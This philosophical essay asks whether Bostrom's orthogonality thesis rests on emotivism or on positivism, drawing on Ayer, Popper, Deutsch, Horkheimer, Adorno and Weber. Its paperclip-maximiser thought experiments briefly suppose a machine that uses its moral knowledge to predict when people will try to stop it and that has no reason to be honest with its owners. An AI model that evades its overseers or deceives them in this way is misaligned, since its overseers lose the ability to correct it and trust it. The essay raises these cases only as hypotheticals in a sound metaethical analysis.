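One way to test whether the orthogonality thesis depends on emotivism is to describe a world for each combination of the two being true or false, and check whether any description contradicts itself. Because the thesis is about what is possible, a strict logician may say that it is true in every world or in none, but the descriptions can still reveal contradictions. To describe a world in which emotivism is false, we can suppose that moral realism is true.

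Emotivism and the orthogonality thesis could both be true. There would then be no moral facts, and people would say "stealing is wrong" to express their disapproval. A company could build a machine that plans better than any human and whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine might learn to say "stealing is wrong" because customers like to hear it, but an emotivist would say it is not making a moral judgement, since it disapproves of nothing. People probably have this combination in mind when they call the thesis positivist.

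Emotivism could be true and the orthogonality thesis false. This would be the case if moral sentences only expressed feelings, but every mind that became intelligent enough ended up with the same feelings. For example, a mind might be able to predict other creatures only by reproducing their pain in itself, and might be unable to do that for long without starting to care about pain. Engineers who tried to build a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would then always get either an unintelligent machine or a kind one.

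Some philosophers have held roughly this view. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* counts Franz Brentano and Oskar Kraus among the thinkers who denied that moral judgements are knowledge but thought that all reasonable people must have the same attitudes. Dörpfeld thought that anyone who listened to his feelings impartially would hear the voice of God, which speaks in the same way to everybody. Being reasonable or impartial takes more than being good at planning, so these thinkers need not have rejected Bostrom's thesis. But anyone who extended their view to every intelligent mind would have to reject the thesis, and could do so without believing in any moral facts.

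Moral realism and the orthogonality thesis could both be true. Suppose cruelty is wrong, and would be wrong even if everybody enjoyed it. A machine that has read everything written on ethics can identify cruel acts with great accuracy, but it uses this knowledge to predict when people will try to stop it, and carries on making paperclips. An externalist about moral motivation would find nothing odd in this, and Bostrom also allows for objective moral facts.

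Moral realism is true and the orthogonality thesis is false in a world where cruelty is wrong, no mind can become good at planning without coming to see this, and whoever sees it acts accordingly. In that world, a paperclip machine upgraded to plan better could stop work and turn to the welfare of the factory's workers. A strengthened version of Häggström's "tall order" describes much the same world.

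None of these descriptions contradicts itself. If the orthogonality thesis entailed or presupposed emotivism, the story of the well-read machine that ignores moral facts would have to contain a contradiction. Moral realism alone does not produce one, though adding universal moral internalism and a machine that fully grasps moral truth would. Emotivism does not entail the thesis either, because shared feelings could make clever minds agree even without shared truths.

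Emotivism gives the thesis some support, because it denies the first premise of the argument that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and become good. But it gives that support only to someone who already has reason to believe emotivism. A defender of the thesis who relied on emotivism would also have to deal with the Frege–Geach problem, which she could avoid by answering that argument in other ways.

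### What defenders of the thesis say about positivism

Yudkowsky says that the orthogonality thesis is not a claim "that moral relativism is true". He considers a reader who infers from it that there are no true moral arguments, because a true moral argument would have to convince everyone and no moral argument convinces a paperclip maximiser. The conclusion does not follow without the first premise, which is a strong form of universal moral internalism.

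Yudkowsky rejected the positivist label in his 2008 essay *No Logical Positivist I*, which is about meaning rather than the orthogonality thesis. He asks the reader to suppose that a chocolate cake formed in the centre of the sun on a certain day and vanished almost at once. No experiment could now show whether this happened, but Yudkowsky thinks the claim is still meaningful, and false.

This is a good objection to the crudest form of the verification principle, but Ayer might have escaped it. He required only that some observation be relevant to a claim, and everything physicists have learned about the sun is relevant to whether cakes form in it. Somebody could also, in principle, have been there to look, as with the mountains on the far side of the moon.

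Scott Alexander, another writer in the same online community, took a friendlier view in *The Power of Positivist Thinking* (2009), published under the name Yvain. He suggested that a statement has meaning if its truth would make a difference to a complete log of everything that happens in the universe, even if no one could ever read the log. The cake passes this test. He also recommended thinking like a positivist about disputes such as whether Islam is a religion of peace. People may agree about who did what and still argue because the phrase expresses an attitude, which is close to what Ayer said about thrift.

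Yudkowsky, like the logical positivists, separates facts from values when he describes a paperclip maximiser as a machine that deals only with questions of fact. But he deliberately leaves open what words like "good" and "justified" mean, because the machine never uses them in its calculations. A logical positivist could not leave that open, because under the verification principle "making paperclips is pointless" must be a definition, a report of something observable, or not a statement of fact at all.

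## Popper's dualism of facts and decisions, and his refusal of the positivist label

Karl Popper separated facts from values as firmly as Ayer did, but he thought that people can be mistaken about values and can correct their mistakes. He called his position critical dualism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). *Making Sense of Critical Dualism* calls the theory one of the most important parts of Popper's thinking about history, morals and politics, but "far from the clearest". Much of the difficulty is in working out what he thought could make one norm better than another.

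### Natural laws and norms

Popper begins with an ambiguity in the word "law". A natural law, such as the law of gravity, describes a regularity that holds without exception. If a stone ever floated upwards, people would conclude that the supposed law was false, rather than that the stone had broken it. A norm, such as the rule against stealing or the procedure for electing members of parliament, is a rule about how people should act. People can enforce it, change it and break it.

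Popper thinks that a norm nobody could break would be pointless. "Do not spend more money than you possess" is worth saying because people often ignore it, but there is no use in forbidding anyone to take more money out of a purse than it contains.

In Popper's account, people at first did not make this distinction and felt that their customs were as inevitable as the sunrise. They came to see it when they noticed that other tribes had different taboos, and that people could break a taboo safely if nobody found out. He credits Protagoras, an older contemporary of Socrates, with the first clear statement of critical dualism.

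### Why a decision does not follow from a fact

Critical dualism is the view that norms and decisions cannot be reduced to facts, though people can criticise and improve them. Popper's main example is the decision to oppose slavery, which does not depend on the supposed fact that all men are born free. Even if they were, some people might want to put others in chains, and if everyone were born in chains, many people would want to remove them. We can respond to a changeable fact by trying to change it, trying to stop others from changing it, or leaving it alone, and the fact does not determine which we should do.

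Popper answers the objection that making a decision is itself a fact by distinguishing the act of deciding from the thing decided. Only the act is a fact. When a council votes to build a flood wall, its vote is an event with causes, such as last winter's flood and the councillors' upbringing. Popper compares this with making statements. If a historian writes that Napoleon died on St Helena, it is a fact that the historian wrote this, but we can't deduce from it that Napoleon died there, because historians make mistakes. Similarly, it is a fact that most people accept the norm "Thou shalt not steal", but the norm does not follow from their accepting it. Someone who knows how many people accept it can still support or oppose it.

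A further fact, Napoleon's death, makes the historian's statement true. Popper has not yet said whether anything similar makes a norm right, so the comparison has a limit.

Popper does allow facts to rule decisions out. If a government decided that everyone must work harder and eat less, the policy would fail beyond a certain point because of human physiology. A policy of working less and eating more would also fail, for economic reasons. But we can't derive how much people ought to work or eat from either impossibility.

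Facts can also count against a norm that people are perfectly able to follow. In the 1940s many British hospitals let parents visit a sick child only once or twice a week. Staff commonly said that visits upset the children, who cried when their parents left but soon settled if nobody came. In 1952 James Robertson, a psychiatric social worker, filmed a two-year-old girl during a stay in hospital. He argued from this and other cases that the quiet children had not settled at all. They had given up hope. One might then argue:

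1. Children whose parents seldom visit go quiet because they despair, not because they are content.
2. Nobody should make a sick child despair without a very good reason.
3. So hospitals should let parents visit more often, unless there is a very good reason not to.

The first line is a discovery about children, and it refutes the usual defence of the old rule. But the third line does not follow without the second, which no film could prove. A matron who cared only about a quiet ward could accept everything Robertson said and keep the rule. In 1959 a government committee recommended that parents be free to visit. People had used facts to criticise the old norm, but they had not deduced the new one from those facts.

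### Man-made but not arbitrary

Popper says that norms are man-made, and he complains that people often take this to mean that one norm is as good as another. He means that people can judge and alter norms, so "we must blame nobody but ourselves for them". He does not claim that anyone deliberately invented morality. He thinks his view is compatible even with the belief that God gave us moral laws. People have claimed divine authority for both equality and inequality, so a believer still has to tell true prophets from false ones and is responsible for the choice.

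Popper points to mathematical systems, plays and symphonies to show that man-made things need not be arbitrary. People made all of them, and some are much better than others. He warns against pressing the comparison too far, because moral decisions, unlike most decisions about music, can be matters of life and death.

This answers the charge that man-made norms *must* be arbitrary, but it does not explain what makes one norm better than another. Popper says we compare existing laws with standards we have decided to adopt, and that these standards are also "of our making". If the matron asks why children's despair should matter more than a quiet ward, Popper in 1945 seems able to answer only that he has decided it does.

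### Standards that can be mistaken

He gave a better answer in "Facts, Standards, and Truth", an addendum written in 1961 for the fourth edition of the book. *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), an online guide to the addendum, traces it to Popper's intensive discussions with the philosopher William Bartley, who thought the original book left too much to faith in reason. In the addendum, Popper attacks intellectual and moral relativism, which he considered the main philosophical malady of the time.

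Popper now writes mostly of "standards" instead of "decisions". The new word suits his purpose because it makes sense to say that a standard is too low, even if everybody has decided to accept it.

Popper holds that truth is not a matter of opinion, even though we have no infallible test of whether a theory is true. A theory can be false although everyone believes it, and one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. He thinks standards are similar. We have no infallible test of what is right either, but we can discover that a standard falls short and find a better one.

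His examples of such discoveries include the badness of cruelty and the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us. He thinks we can improve this rule by treating others, where reasonable, as *they* would like to be treated. A man who loves surprise parties might follow the original rule and throw one for his shy sister, but under the improved rule he would take her out to a quiet dinner.

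Popper also distinguishes proposals from propositions. If a committee accepts the proposition that a river is two metres deep, this has no effect on the river. If it accepts the proposal that nobody may build within fifty metres of the bank, it creates a new standard, at least provisionally. The vote doesn't make the standard a good one, since the river may turn out to flood land sixty metres from the bank.

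This is quite different from emotivism. Suppose the matron and a nurse come to agree about why the children are quiet, but the nurse still calls the visiting rule cruel and the matron still defends it. Ayer would say that they have different feelings and nothing left to argue about, whereas Popper would say that they can still criticise each other's standards and that one of them may be mistaken. Popper also had no theory of meaning like Ayer's, and was more interested in how people could arrive at better rules than in what they mean by moral words.

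The difference was smaller in 1945. In Chapter 5, Popper says that we can call a norm true or false "only in a metaphorical sense", because it gives directions and does not describe a fact. That is close to Carnap's view that moral sentences are commands. An emotivist could also use Popper's later language and treat "our standards have improved" as an expression of approval for the way they have changed. Popper can resist this only if our standards can fall short of something besides the standards we later come to hold. Statements can fall short of the facts, and Popper explained this with the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth, on which the statement that snow is white is true if snow is white. He had no equally clear account of what standards can fall short of. He clearly meant to resist the emotivist reading, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes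 him as an opponent of scepticism and relativism in human affairs as well as in science.

### Why Popper said he was not a positivist

Popper's critics in Frankfurt nevertheless called him a positivist. His fullest reply is "Reason or Revolution?", a review of the German edition of the Tübingen debate. Adorno and colleagues include the review in the English edition. Popper blames the label on a simple mistake about his first book, *Logik der Forschung* (1934). The book criticised the Vienna Circle, but two of the Circle's leading members published it in their series, and people who "judge books by their covers", he says, took him for a member.

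Popper's first reason for refusing the label was that he wanted a test of whether a theory is scientific, while the Vienna Circle wanted a test of whether a statement is meaningful. He thought a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All copper expands when heated" is scientific because a copper bar that shrank when heated would contradict it. Some ancient Greeks said that the world consists of atoms, but they did not say how large the atoms were or how anyone might detect them, so no observation could contradict the claim. Popper would call this metaphysics, but he thought metaphysical claims could be meaningful and had often helped scientists form theories that they could later test.

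Popper also rejected the idea that scientists arrive at theories by carefully generalising from what they observe. He thought that theories are daring guesses and that observation is mainly useful for refuting them. "Throughout my life I have combated positivist epistemology" (theory of knowledge), he writes. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he even accepts responsibility for killing logical positivism.

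His second reason concerns ethics. Chapter 5 of *The Open Society* attacks a view he calls ethical positivism, which holds that the only norms are those a society has actually set up, or "posited". He sums it up as "what is, is good". If a country's law requires people to return runaway slaves to their owners, an ethical positivist has to say that returning them is right, because he recognizes no other standard by which to condemn the law. Popper says that ethical positivists have usually been conservative or authoritarian, but admits that some have been humane and have argued that if all norms are arbitrary, we may as well be tolerant.

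Popper poses a dilemma for the ethical positivist who says that we must accept the existing norms because we can find no better ones. If this "must" is just another existing norm, it gives the others no support. If the positivist is instead asking us to see for ourselves that accepting the existing norms is best, then we can judge norms after all.

Popper had accused Hegel of this kind of positivism for holding that what is real is reasonable, so he was unimpressed when Adorno and Habermas claimed that his own method bound him to defend society as it was. The two sides were using the word in nearly opposite ways. Popper called people positivists about ethics if they reduced norms to facts, which he fiercely opposed. Habermas applied the word to people who separated norms from facts so sharply that reason could deal only with the facts, and he saw Popper as a clear example.

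### Whether his refusal settles the matter

Popper's refusal of the positivist label doesn't settle whether it fits him, because a person can sincerely reject a label and be wrong. If a denial were enough, the critics at Tübingen would have had no one to criticise, since nobody there claimed to be a positivist.

The critics' best case is that positivism is a family of views, and that people can belong to the family without sharing every feature. In his introduction to the English edition, David Frisby says that positivism has taken different forms at different times. He reports that Habermas regards the logical positivism of Vienna as only one of them, so Popper's quarrel with Vienna does not put him outside the family. The book contains several definitions of positivism and of scientism, a related term Habermas uses for the belief that science is the only kind of knowledge. Popper fits some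 of these definitions much better than others.

| Source of the definition | What makes a view positivist or scientistic | Does Popper's view fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred Schmidt, a colleague of Adorno's | It treats the methods of the sciences as the only valid way to knowledge, and overemphasises facts that the senses can establish | No |
| G. H. von Wright, philosopher | It holds that all sciences share one method, takes mathematical physics as the ideal, and explains events by general laws | Largely |
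| Karl-Otto Apel, philosopher | It rests on three premises, one of which is that no value judgement follows from facts | He accepts that premise |
| Paul Lorenzen, philosopher | It denies that reason can justify practical principles | Only if criticism does not count as justification |
| Popper, on ethics | It reduces norms to the norms that already exist | No |

Von Wright's definition comes closest to fitting Popper. Popper argued elsewhere that the natural and social sciences share a method, and in chapter 5 he says there are natural laws of social life, such as those economists state about international trade. Lorenzen's definition is harder to apply. Popper thought reason could *prove* neither a practical principle nor a law of physics. In both cases he wanted people to propose something, criticise it, and keep it only while it survived criticism. Habermas thought this still left our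 ultimate ends to decision alone.

When people called Popper's view of social science positivistic, he replied that they seemed to assume positivism was at least the right philosophy for physics. He thought it was wrong there too. His ally Hans Albert complained that Adorno had only a vague idea of positivism and applied the label to whatever he thought deserved criticism.

Popper does resemble the positivists, as his critics say, in separating norms from facts and explaining social events by general laws. But separating norms from facts is weak evidence of positivism, because G. E. Moore also held that no fact of nature entails that anything is good, and he believed in objective moral truths that we know by intuition.

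### Norms and possible agents

Critical dualism and the orthogonality thesis both allow someone to know all the facts without being committed to any particular aim. But Popper asked how people justify norms and who is responsible for them, while Bostrom asks which agents could exist, so either view could be true without the other.

Even if Popper is right that nobody can deduce a norm from facts, it might still be a law of psychology that every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to care about suffering. Popper could accept such a law, since he admits that our decisions have causes. The law would not justify the norm "relieve suffering", just as the popularity of "Thou shalt not steal" does not justify that norm. But it would make an equally intelligent paperclip maximiser impossible, so the orthogonality thesis would be false.

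Even if Popper were wrong, and someone proved from facts about children alone that hospitals ought to admit their parents, a machine that wanted only paperclips might check the proof, find no mistake, and go on making paperclips. Or it might never look at the proof, because doing so wouldn't help it make paperclips. An opponent could still appeal to universal moral internalism, but that view doesn't follow from the claim that norms can be deduced from facts.

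Critical dualism gives the thesis limited support. It implies that a machine that had learned every fact could not work out what to do by deduction alone, in the way it might work out the next prime number. It leaves open whether the machine could improve its standards in some other way, and the 1961 addendum describes one.

Popper's remarks about responsibility are harder to apply to machines. He says that responsibility and decisions enter the natural world "only with us". If that is true, a paperclip maximiser has not adopted a norm. It makes paperclips because of how it works, just as a kettle switches itself off, and nothing follows from this fact about whether anyone ought to make paperclips. The people who built it made the decision and are to blame for it. But Popper was writing about human beings in 1945, and had no reason to consider a machine that could reflect on its own aims.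 Some of his followers now think that any machine with truly general intelligence would reflect on its aims, and would not remain a paperclip maximiser for long.

### The Popperian case against the thesis

The best known of these followers is the quantum physicist David Deutsch. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues for leaving an artificial general intelligence (AGI) free to make its own conjectures. His argument is more about what minds are and how knowledge grows than about Bostrom's wording, but if he is right, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend.

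Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* reports that he thinks there can be only one type of person. The argument draws on the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that one general-purpose computer can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A mind that could create explanations would therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory.

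An AGI would be such a mind, and hence a person. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin say that an ordinary AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of an AGI. A chess program is useful because it pursues the one aim its programmers gave it, whereas a person playing chess can decide to let a child win, or to give up the game and learn the cello.

Deutsch said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that error correction is the whole point of human thought. If there are errors about what is worth doing, a mind that corrects errors can correct those too. In *Objective Morality II*, Hall explains Deutsch's view that morality is as objective as mathematics or physics, and that the question "What should we do next?" has better and worse answers. Hall uses each moral theory to criticise proposals about what to do, without treating any of them as the foundation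 for the rest. He adds a rule against destroying the means of correcting errors.

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) applies Popper's method to a moral belief. If an enslaved American had written a bestselling book in the nineteenth century, this would not have contradicted the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, since no observation could. But it might have ruined the explanation that made many people believe the claim, just as Robertson's work ruined the explanation for the visiting rule. Following the mathematician Jacob Bronowski, Deutsch also says that the search for knowledge requires values of its own. Scientists have to care about truth and be willing to change their minds, and their community has to be honest and tolerant.

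On this view, a mind clever enough to transform the world to make paperclips could also ask why paperclips matter, find no good explanation, and give them up. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* similarly concludes that a real AGI would be a person who creates knowledge, not a scaled-up optimiser. In a blog post, Häggström (2022) quotes an admirer of Deutsch who calls attempts to build a "friendly" AI a kind of mind control. The admirer thinks they are bound to fail because designers could not limit a universal mind without losing nearly all its usefulness.

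A defender of the orthogonality thesis can begin with Popper's fallibilism, his view that we may always be wrong. A mind that can correct its mistakes won't necessarily do so. On Deutsch's account, all human beings are universal explainers, including slave owners who had read a great deal of philosophy. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a version of Armstrong's paper, begins by observing that scientists and mathematicians are the stereotype of high intelligence, yet their morals have been "all over the map". Deutsch can answer that such people needed more time and more criticism, but to refute the thesis he would have to show that no highly intelligent mind could persist in its moral mistakes forever.

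The defender can also ask what the machine would count as an error. The nurse could criticise the visiting rule because she already thought that children's despair was bad. A paperclip maximiser would judge its goal by the number of paperclips, as in Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon, and would see nothing to correct. A Popperian will say that this wrongly assumes all criticism must start from a fixed standard, since people also notice that their standards conflict or that they can't explain why they hold them. This is true of people, who have many standards and often want reasons for them. But a machine with a single standard would have no such conflicts, and it might seek excellent explanations in metallurgy without seeking any explanation of why it should make paperclips.

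Much the same is true of the values that science requires. A machine that wanted paperclips would have good reason to care about the truth about steel and to drop a theory of steel that had failed. It would have no such reason to be honest with its owners. Bronowski's point about tolerance is stronger if great discoveries always need a community of independent minds, but copies of a single machine might tolerate one another's theories while sharing the goal of making paperclips.

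A machine with a fixed goal could consider certain thoughts without acting on them, whereas Häggström's anonymous critic supposes that it would have to be unable to think them. Deutsch's followers can reply that the machine would still never seriously criticise one idea, and that a mind can't protect one idea without becoming worse at thinking about the rest. If they could show this, they would have a real argument against the thesis, because it would connect moral improvement with intelligence in Bostrom's sense. So far they have mostly argued from the general nature of explanation, and have not identified anything that a machine with a fixed goal couldn't discover.

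Deutsch also claims in his talk that shackling an AGI's thinking would be slavery. That may be an excellent reason not to build a paperclip maximiser, but it isn't evidence that building one is impossible.

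## The Frankfurt School's wider use of the word positivist

Popper's critics knew that he had opposed the Vienna Circle. In a footnote on the first page of his introduction to the volume he published with colleagues, Adorno grants that Popper and Albert keep their distance from logical positivism, but adds that the reader will soon see why people still regard them as positivists. Because nobody in the debate accepted the label, the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf spoke of a "third man" in it, and Anthony Giddens compared the debate to *Hamlet* without the prince.

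The Frankfurt School used "positivist" broadly, for any view that limits reason to facts and means and excludes ends. A person can hold such a view without having a theory of meaning or an opinion about the Vienna Circle. The Frankfurt School thought the view deserved a name because they believed people had once expected much more of reason.

### Two ideas of reason

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Max Horkheimer (1947), a philosopher who helped found the Frankfurt School, distinguishes subjective from objective reason. He begins with an ordinary man who, when pressed to explain what reason is, says that reasonable things are useful and that a reasonable man can work out what is useful to him. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason, the ability to work out what is likely to happen and so choose suitable means to an end one already has. People who rely on it alone take their ends more or less for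 granted. If they examine their ends at all, they ask only whether these help them, or their community, to survive.

Suppose a county council must decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir or spare the village there. The councillors can use subjective reason to compare the two plans as means to something else, such as the county's income. But they can't calculate whether the village is worth more in itself than the reservoir. According to Horkheimer, anyone who recognises only subjective reason has to regard that question as meaningless.

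Objective reason is an older idea, which Horkheimer finds in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They thought that reason exists in the world as well as in people's minds. In their view, nature and society have a reasonable order that includes human beings and their aims, and a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits that order. The councillor's question then has an answer, at least in principle. They accepted that reason also includes calculating means, but considered this a small part of it. In the *Republic*, Plato even tried to prove that someone who lives by objective reason will be successful and happy.

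Horkheimer grants that people needed the critical thinking that undermined this idea, because it freed them from superstition. He also admits that talk of a greatest good now sounds mythological. But the critics carried on until they no longer believed in any objective order. Justice, equality and tolerance remained aims, some of them written into constitutions, but nobody could still claim that reason supported them. Horkheimer says that calling justice better in itself than injustice now sounds as meaningless as calling an egg better than milk.

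He thinks this is politically dangerous. If a powerful economic group would gain from a dictatorship and has a good chance of setting one up, subjective reason gives its members no objection except that the plan might go wrong for them. "Dictatorship is bad" is then rationally valid only for people who don't benefit from it. This vividly describes what people lose by giving up objective reason, but an unwelcome consequence is not evidence that there is an objective order. The dictator's opponents can also resist him without proving that dictatorship is bad, as Popper thought people could oppose slavery without a proof.

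Horkheimer uses Bertrand Russell as an example of an inconsistent philosopher. Russell held that ethical judgements have no property like truth, yet wrote, "What is horrible I will see as horrible." Horkheimer says that to be consistent, Russell would have to call the horror an illusion, and praises him for having the courage to be inconsistent. An emotivist like Ayer would see no inconsistency, because someone who only expresses a feeling is under no illusion and can go on being horrified.

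### Adorno's reasons for a single name

Adorno builds on Horkheimer's account of subjective reason. He admits that "positivistic" may be too loaded and offers "scientistic" as a word Popper might accept. Popper was unlikely to accept it, because he used "scientism" to mean aping what people wrongly take to be the scientific method.

Adorno is mainly interested in what he thinks Popper and the Vienna Circle share, beginning with the priority they give to formal logic. Popper considers a contradiction in a theory to be a fault in the theory, but Adorno thinks the fault may lie in society. Following Marx, he says that the exchange of labour for wages is both just and unjust, because worker and employer trade things of equal value and yet the trade keeps one class dependent on another. A logician would ask him to distinguish two senses of "just". Adorno replies that even if this could be done,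 the conflict would still exist, and only a change in society could remove it. Popper could agree about the conflict and still say that "contradiction" is the wrong word for it.

Adorno also thinks that positivists are less objective than they suppose, and says they are entangled in "subjective, instrumental reason". He complains that when a sociologist classifies differences of rank as "status" and "prestige", she makes rank look permanent. If she explained it instead by who has power over whom, her readers might notice that people could abolish it. His main criticism is that positivists refuse to consider how society as a whole dominates its members, and suppress the wish for it to become something else.

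The title of Habermas's 1964 reply to Albert, translated as "A Positivistically Bisected Rationalism", summarizes his criticism. The German word for "bisected", *halbiert*, means "cut in half". Habermas charged that rationalists of this kind reason about means but leave ultimate ends to mere decision. He thus granted that Popper and Albert were rationalists, but accused them of mistaking half of reason for the whole. David Frisby similarly reports that Habermas saw equating scientific rationality with rationality in general as a crucial feature of scientism.

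The wide sense is unclear because the critics did not reserve it for people who separate facts from values. Adorno calls the French sociologist Émile Durkheim a positivist in the same sentence in which he reports that Durkheim rejected an absolute separation of value from knowledge. *Positivism and ideology* (2013), an article on Adorno's part in the dispute, finds that the word has diverse and even contradictory meanings there.

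### Weber and value-freedom

The German sociologist Max Weber is a good test of the wide sense because he firmly separated facts from values but had no verification principle. He died in 1920, before the Vienna Circle took shape. Adorno traces the German habit of separating the two largely to him.

In 1909 Weber and his colleagues in the Verein für Sozialpolitik, an association of economists who favoured social reform, met in Vienna and quarrelled over whether a science of economics could include judgements about what ought to be done. Schurz describes Weber's opponents as professors who thought social scientists should proclaim value judgements from the lectern with the authority of science. Weber answered that neither logic nor observation can justify value judgements, because these arise from people's interests and their outlook on life. He concluded that scientists should state facts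 and keep them clearly apart from their own values, a doctrine known as value-freedom.

The doctrine is easy to exaggerate. Weber thought sociologists could study what people value, since "most of the village disapproves of divorce" is a statement of fact. He accepted that a scholar's values help determine what she finds worth studying. He also wanted the association to remain a place for political argument, and thought value-free research might need a separate organisation.

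Schurz defends a version that applies only to the stage at which scientists test their claims. A drug company's wish for profit may lead researchers to ask which antidepressant works best. Schurz argues that once they have made the question precise, the company's wish has no bearing on how they should answer it. They might find that drugs do little for certain kinds of depression and that psychotherapy works better. Values matter again when people decide how to use the result.

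Adorno thinks that nobody can keep facts and values apart. He argues that someone who studies the effects of art but refuses to distinguish an honest work from calculated kitsch will fail to notice when the makers of kitsch are manipulating the public. He adds that preferring true judgements to false ones already involves valuing something, and that Weber's own book on Protestantism and capitalism was an attack on Marx. Schurz can answer the point about truth, because he asks scientists to be neutral only about values outside science, such as wealth and power. The point about Marx is also weak, since someone can set out to refute Marx and still get the facts right. The example of kitsch is harder to answer. It suggests that some facts about culture are hard even to notice without judging quality, though it doesn't explain how anyone could establish that the judgement is correct.

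In a footnote, Horkheimer puts Weber on the subjective side because, he says, Weber recognised no kind of rationality by which a person could choose between ends. He does this even though the distinction Weber's school drew between functional and substantial rationality sounds rather like his own contrast. If Weber belongs there, the group is very large. It includes Russell, Carnap, Popper as his critics read him, the many English philosophers since Locke whom Horkheimer mentions, and the ordinary man with whom Horkheimer began.

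### The thesis, clause by clause

Scholars do not seem to have called the orthogonality thesis positivist in print, or to have used Horkheimer to interpret AI alignment, the attempt to give machines the goals we want them to have. The nearest thing is *dialectic of enlightenment*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum named after a book by Horkheimer and Adorno. Its writer offers only "half-formed thoughts". The charge that the thesis is positivist in the wide sense is therefore a reconstruction, which applies what the critics said about Popper and Weber to a claim Bostrom made about fifty years later.

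The charge is correct about intelligence. When the thesis refers to "more or less any level of intelligence", Bostrom means skill at finding means to given ends, which is very nearly what Horkheimer means by subjective reason.

The words "more or less any final goal" fit the wide sense too. In Bostrom's picture, an agent uses its intelligence to pursue its final goal but doesn't get the goal from it. The goal may come from a designer, from training or from an accident. Horkheimer complained of this separation when he wrote that thought had come to serve "any particular endeavor, good or bad". Bostrom takes the separation further, because the people Horkheimer describes fall back on self-preservation when they question their ends, whereas Bostrom's machine need not value its survival for its own sake. He expects most such machines to protect themselves anyway, but only because surviving usually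 helps them achieve their goals.

The Frankfurt School's use of "positivist" stops fitting the orthogonality thesis at the words "could in principle be combined", because a claim about which agents are possible doesn't restrict what counts as reason. Saying that a person could have perfect pitch and no taste doesn't imply that music is only pitch. Bostrom says explicitly that his thesis is about intelligence, not reason or rationality, because some philosophers use those words for something richer. He also says that it can be important to ask whether an agent's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable. He therefore doesn't make the mistake Habermas accused his opponents of, which was to treat half of reason as the whole.

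Bostrom concentrates on skill with means because it matters most for predicting what a machine would do, and he leaves the richer kind of reason to others. A critic might reply that his choice of word therefore makes little difference, and that his approach could look like another case of what Horkheimer described, where people judge reason only by its usefulness in controlling nature and other people. But Bostrom does not hold up skill with means as an ideal, as Weber did with keeping scientists' values out of their findings. He warns that people might build a superbly skilful machine with a worthless goal, such as a paperclip maximiser, which is more or less what Horkheimer feared, in the form of a machine.

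Horkheimer's book says that positivists stress the formal side of subjective reason, meaning that it has no content of its own, while pragmatists stress its use as an instrument for purposes that come from elsewhere. Bostrom's definition is about reason as an instrument, so Horkheimer might have called the thesis pragmatist rather than positivist.

### Objective reason in Parfit and in Horkheimer

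Bostrom also uses the phrase "objective reason", which he takes from Parfit, for something a highly intelligent agent might lack. Parfit and Horkheimer mean different things by the phrase, but both think people can use reason to criticise ends, so both disagree with Hume about the scratched finger.

Parfit writes about what individuals have reason to want, such as to avoid agony even on a Tuesday. Such reasons don't require a reasonable order in nature. Horkheimer describes a belief in such an order, which includes institutions and the relations between social classes. On that view, a society could be unreasonable even if each member responded sensibly to his own situation.

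The difference affects how a clever machine might discover objective reason. A machine could plan well without the sensitivity that Parfit has in mind. But a superb predictor would find it harder to overlook an order that runs through nature and society, provided that the order affects what happens. If Plato was right that people who live against this order fail, the machine might discover this and decide to follow it. But it would do so to make more paperclips, just as a cynical shopkeeper may be honest to attract customers. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a believer in objective reason would have to add that perceiving the order changes what any mind *ultimately* wants.

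The Frankfurt critics have a reason not to add that skill with means always brings good ends, since this would undermine their complaint that modern people had grown ever better at finding means while losing the ability to judge ends. The complaint doesn't entail the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns human societies with certain bad ends, whereas the thesis covers more or less every goal that a possible mind could have. But anyone who accepts the complaint grants that great skill and terrible ends can occur together.

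Adorno suggests at one point that people who think only about means become bad at choosing them. Writing during the Vietnam War, he partly blames America's difficulties on generals who relied on calculation and could not anticipate the tactics of Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, because those tactics were irrational by their standards. If a narrow concern with means always had this effect, a brilliant paperclip maximiser might be impossible. But by Adorno's account the generals lacked imagination. In Bostrom's terms they were poor at prediction, and so not very intelligent. A machine with more imagination could still have paperclips as its only goal. Giap was better at prediction, and he used that skill for a goal the generals thought bad.

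### How useful the label is

Popper complained that his critics used "positivist" so broadly that it covered him, a lifelong opponent of positivism. They answered that the structure of a view matters more than which philosophers its author quarrelled with. This is a fair principle. Zoologists group whales with cows rather than sharks, although whales look more like sharks, and the grouping is useful because it lets them infer much else about whales, such as that they breathe air and suckle their young.

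We can infer very little about someone's view of morality from the fact that they are positivist in the wide sense. Carnap thought that moral sentences were commands, while Popper came to think that whole societies could be mistaken about right and wrong. If Adorno is right, Durkheim did not even separate facts from values. To call the orthogonality thesis positivist in this sense is to say that Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, which is already clear from his definition.

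The label "positivist" can also mislead, because most people associate it with the Vienna Circle. They may suppose that Church's objection to the verification criterion, or emotivism's difficulty with clauses such as "if stealing is wrong", counts against the orthogonality thesis. Horkheimer's own terms are less likely to cause this confusion. A person can agree that a paperclip maximiser would have subjective reason and lack objective reason, whether or not she believes that objective reason exists.

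## How the fact-value split reached economics and artificial intelligence

The orthogonality thesis could descend historically from logical positivism without depending on it for its truth. The most likely route is through economics. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that economics could not judge ends. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave people's preferences a mathematical form, and Herbert Simon separated facts from values in his analysis of officials' decisions. Simon later helped found artificial intelligence, and its textbooks came to describe an agent that maximises whatever objective its designers choose.

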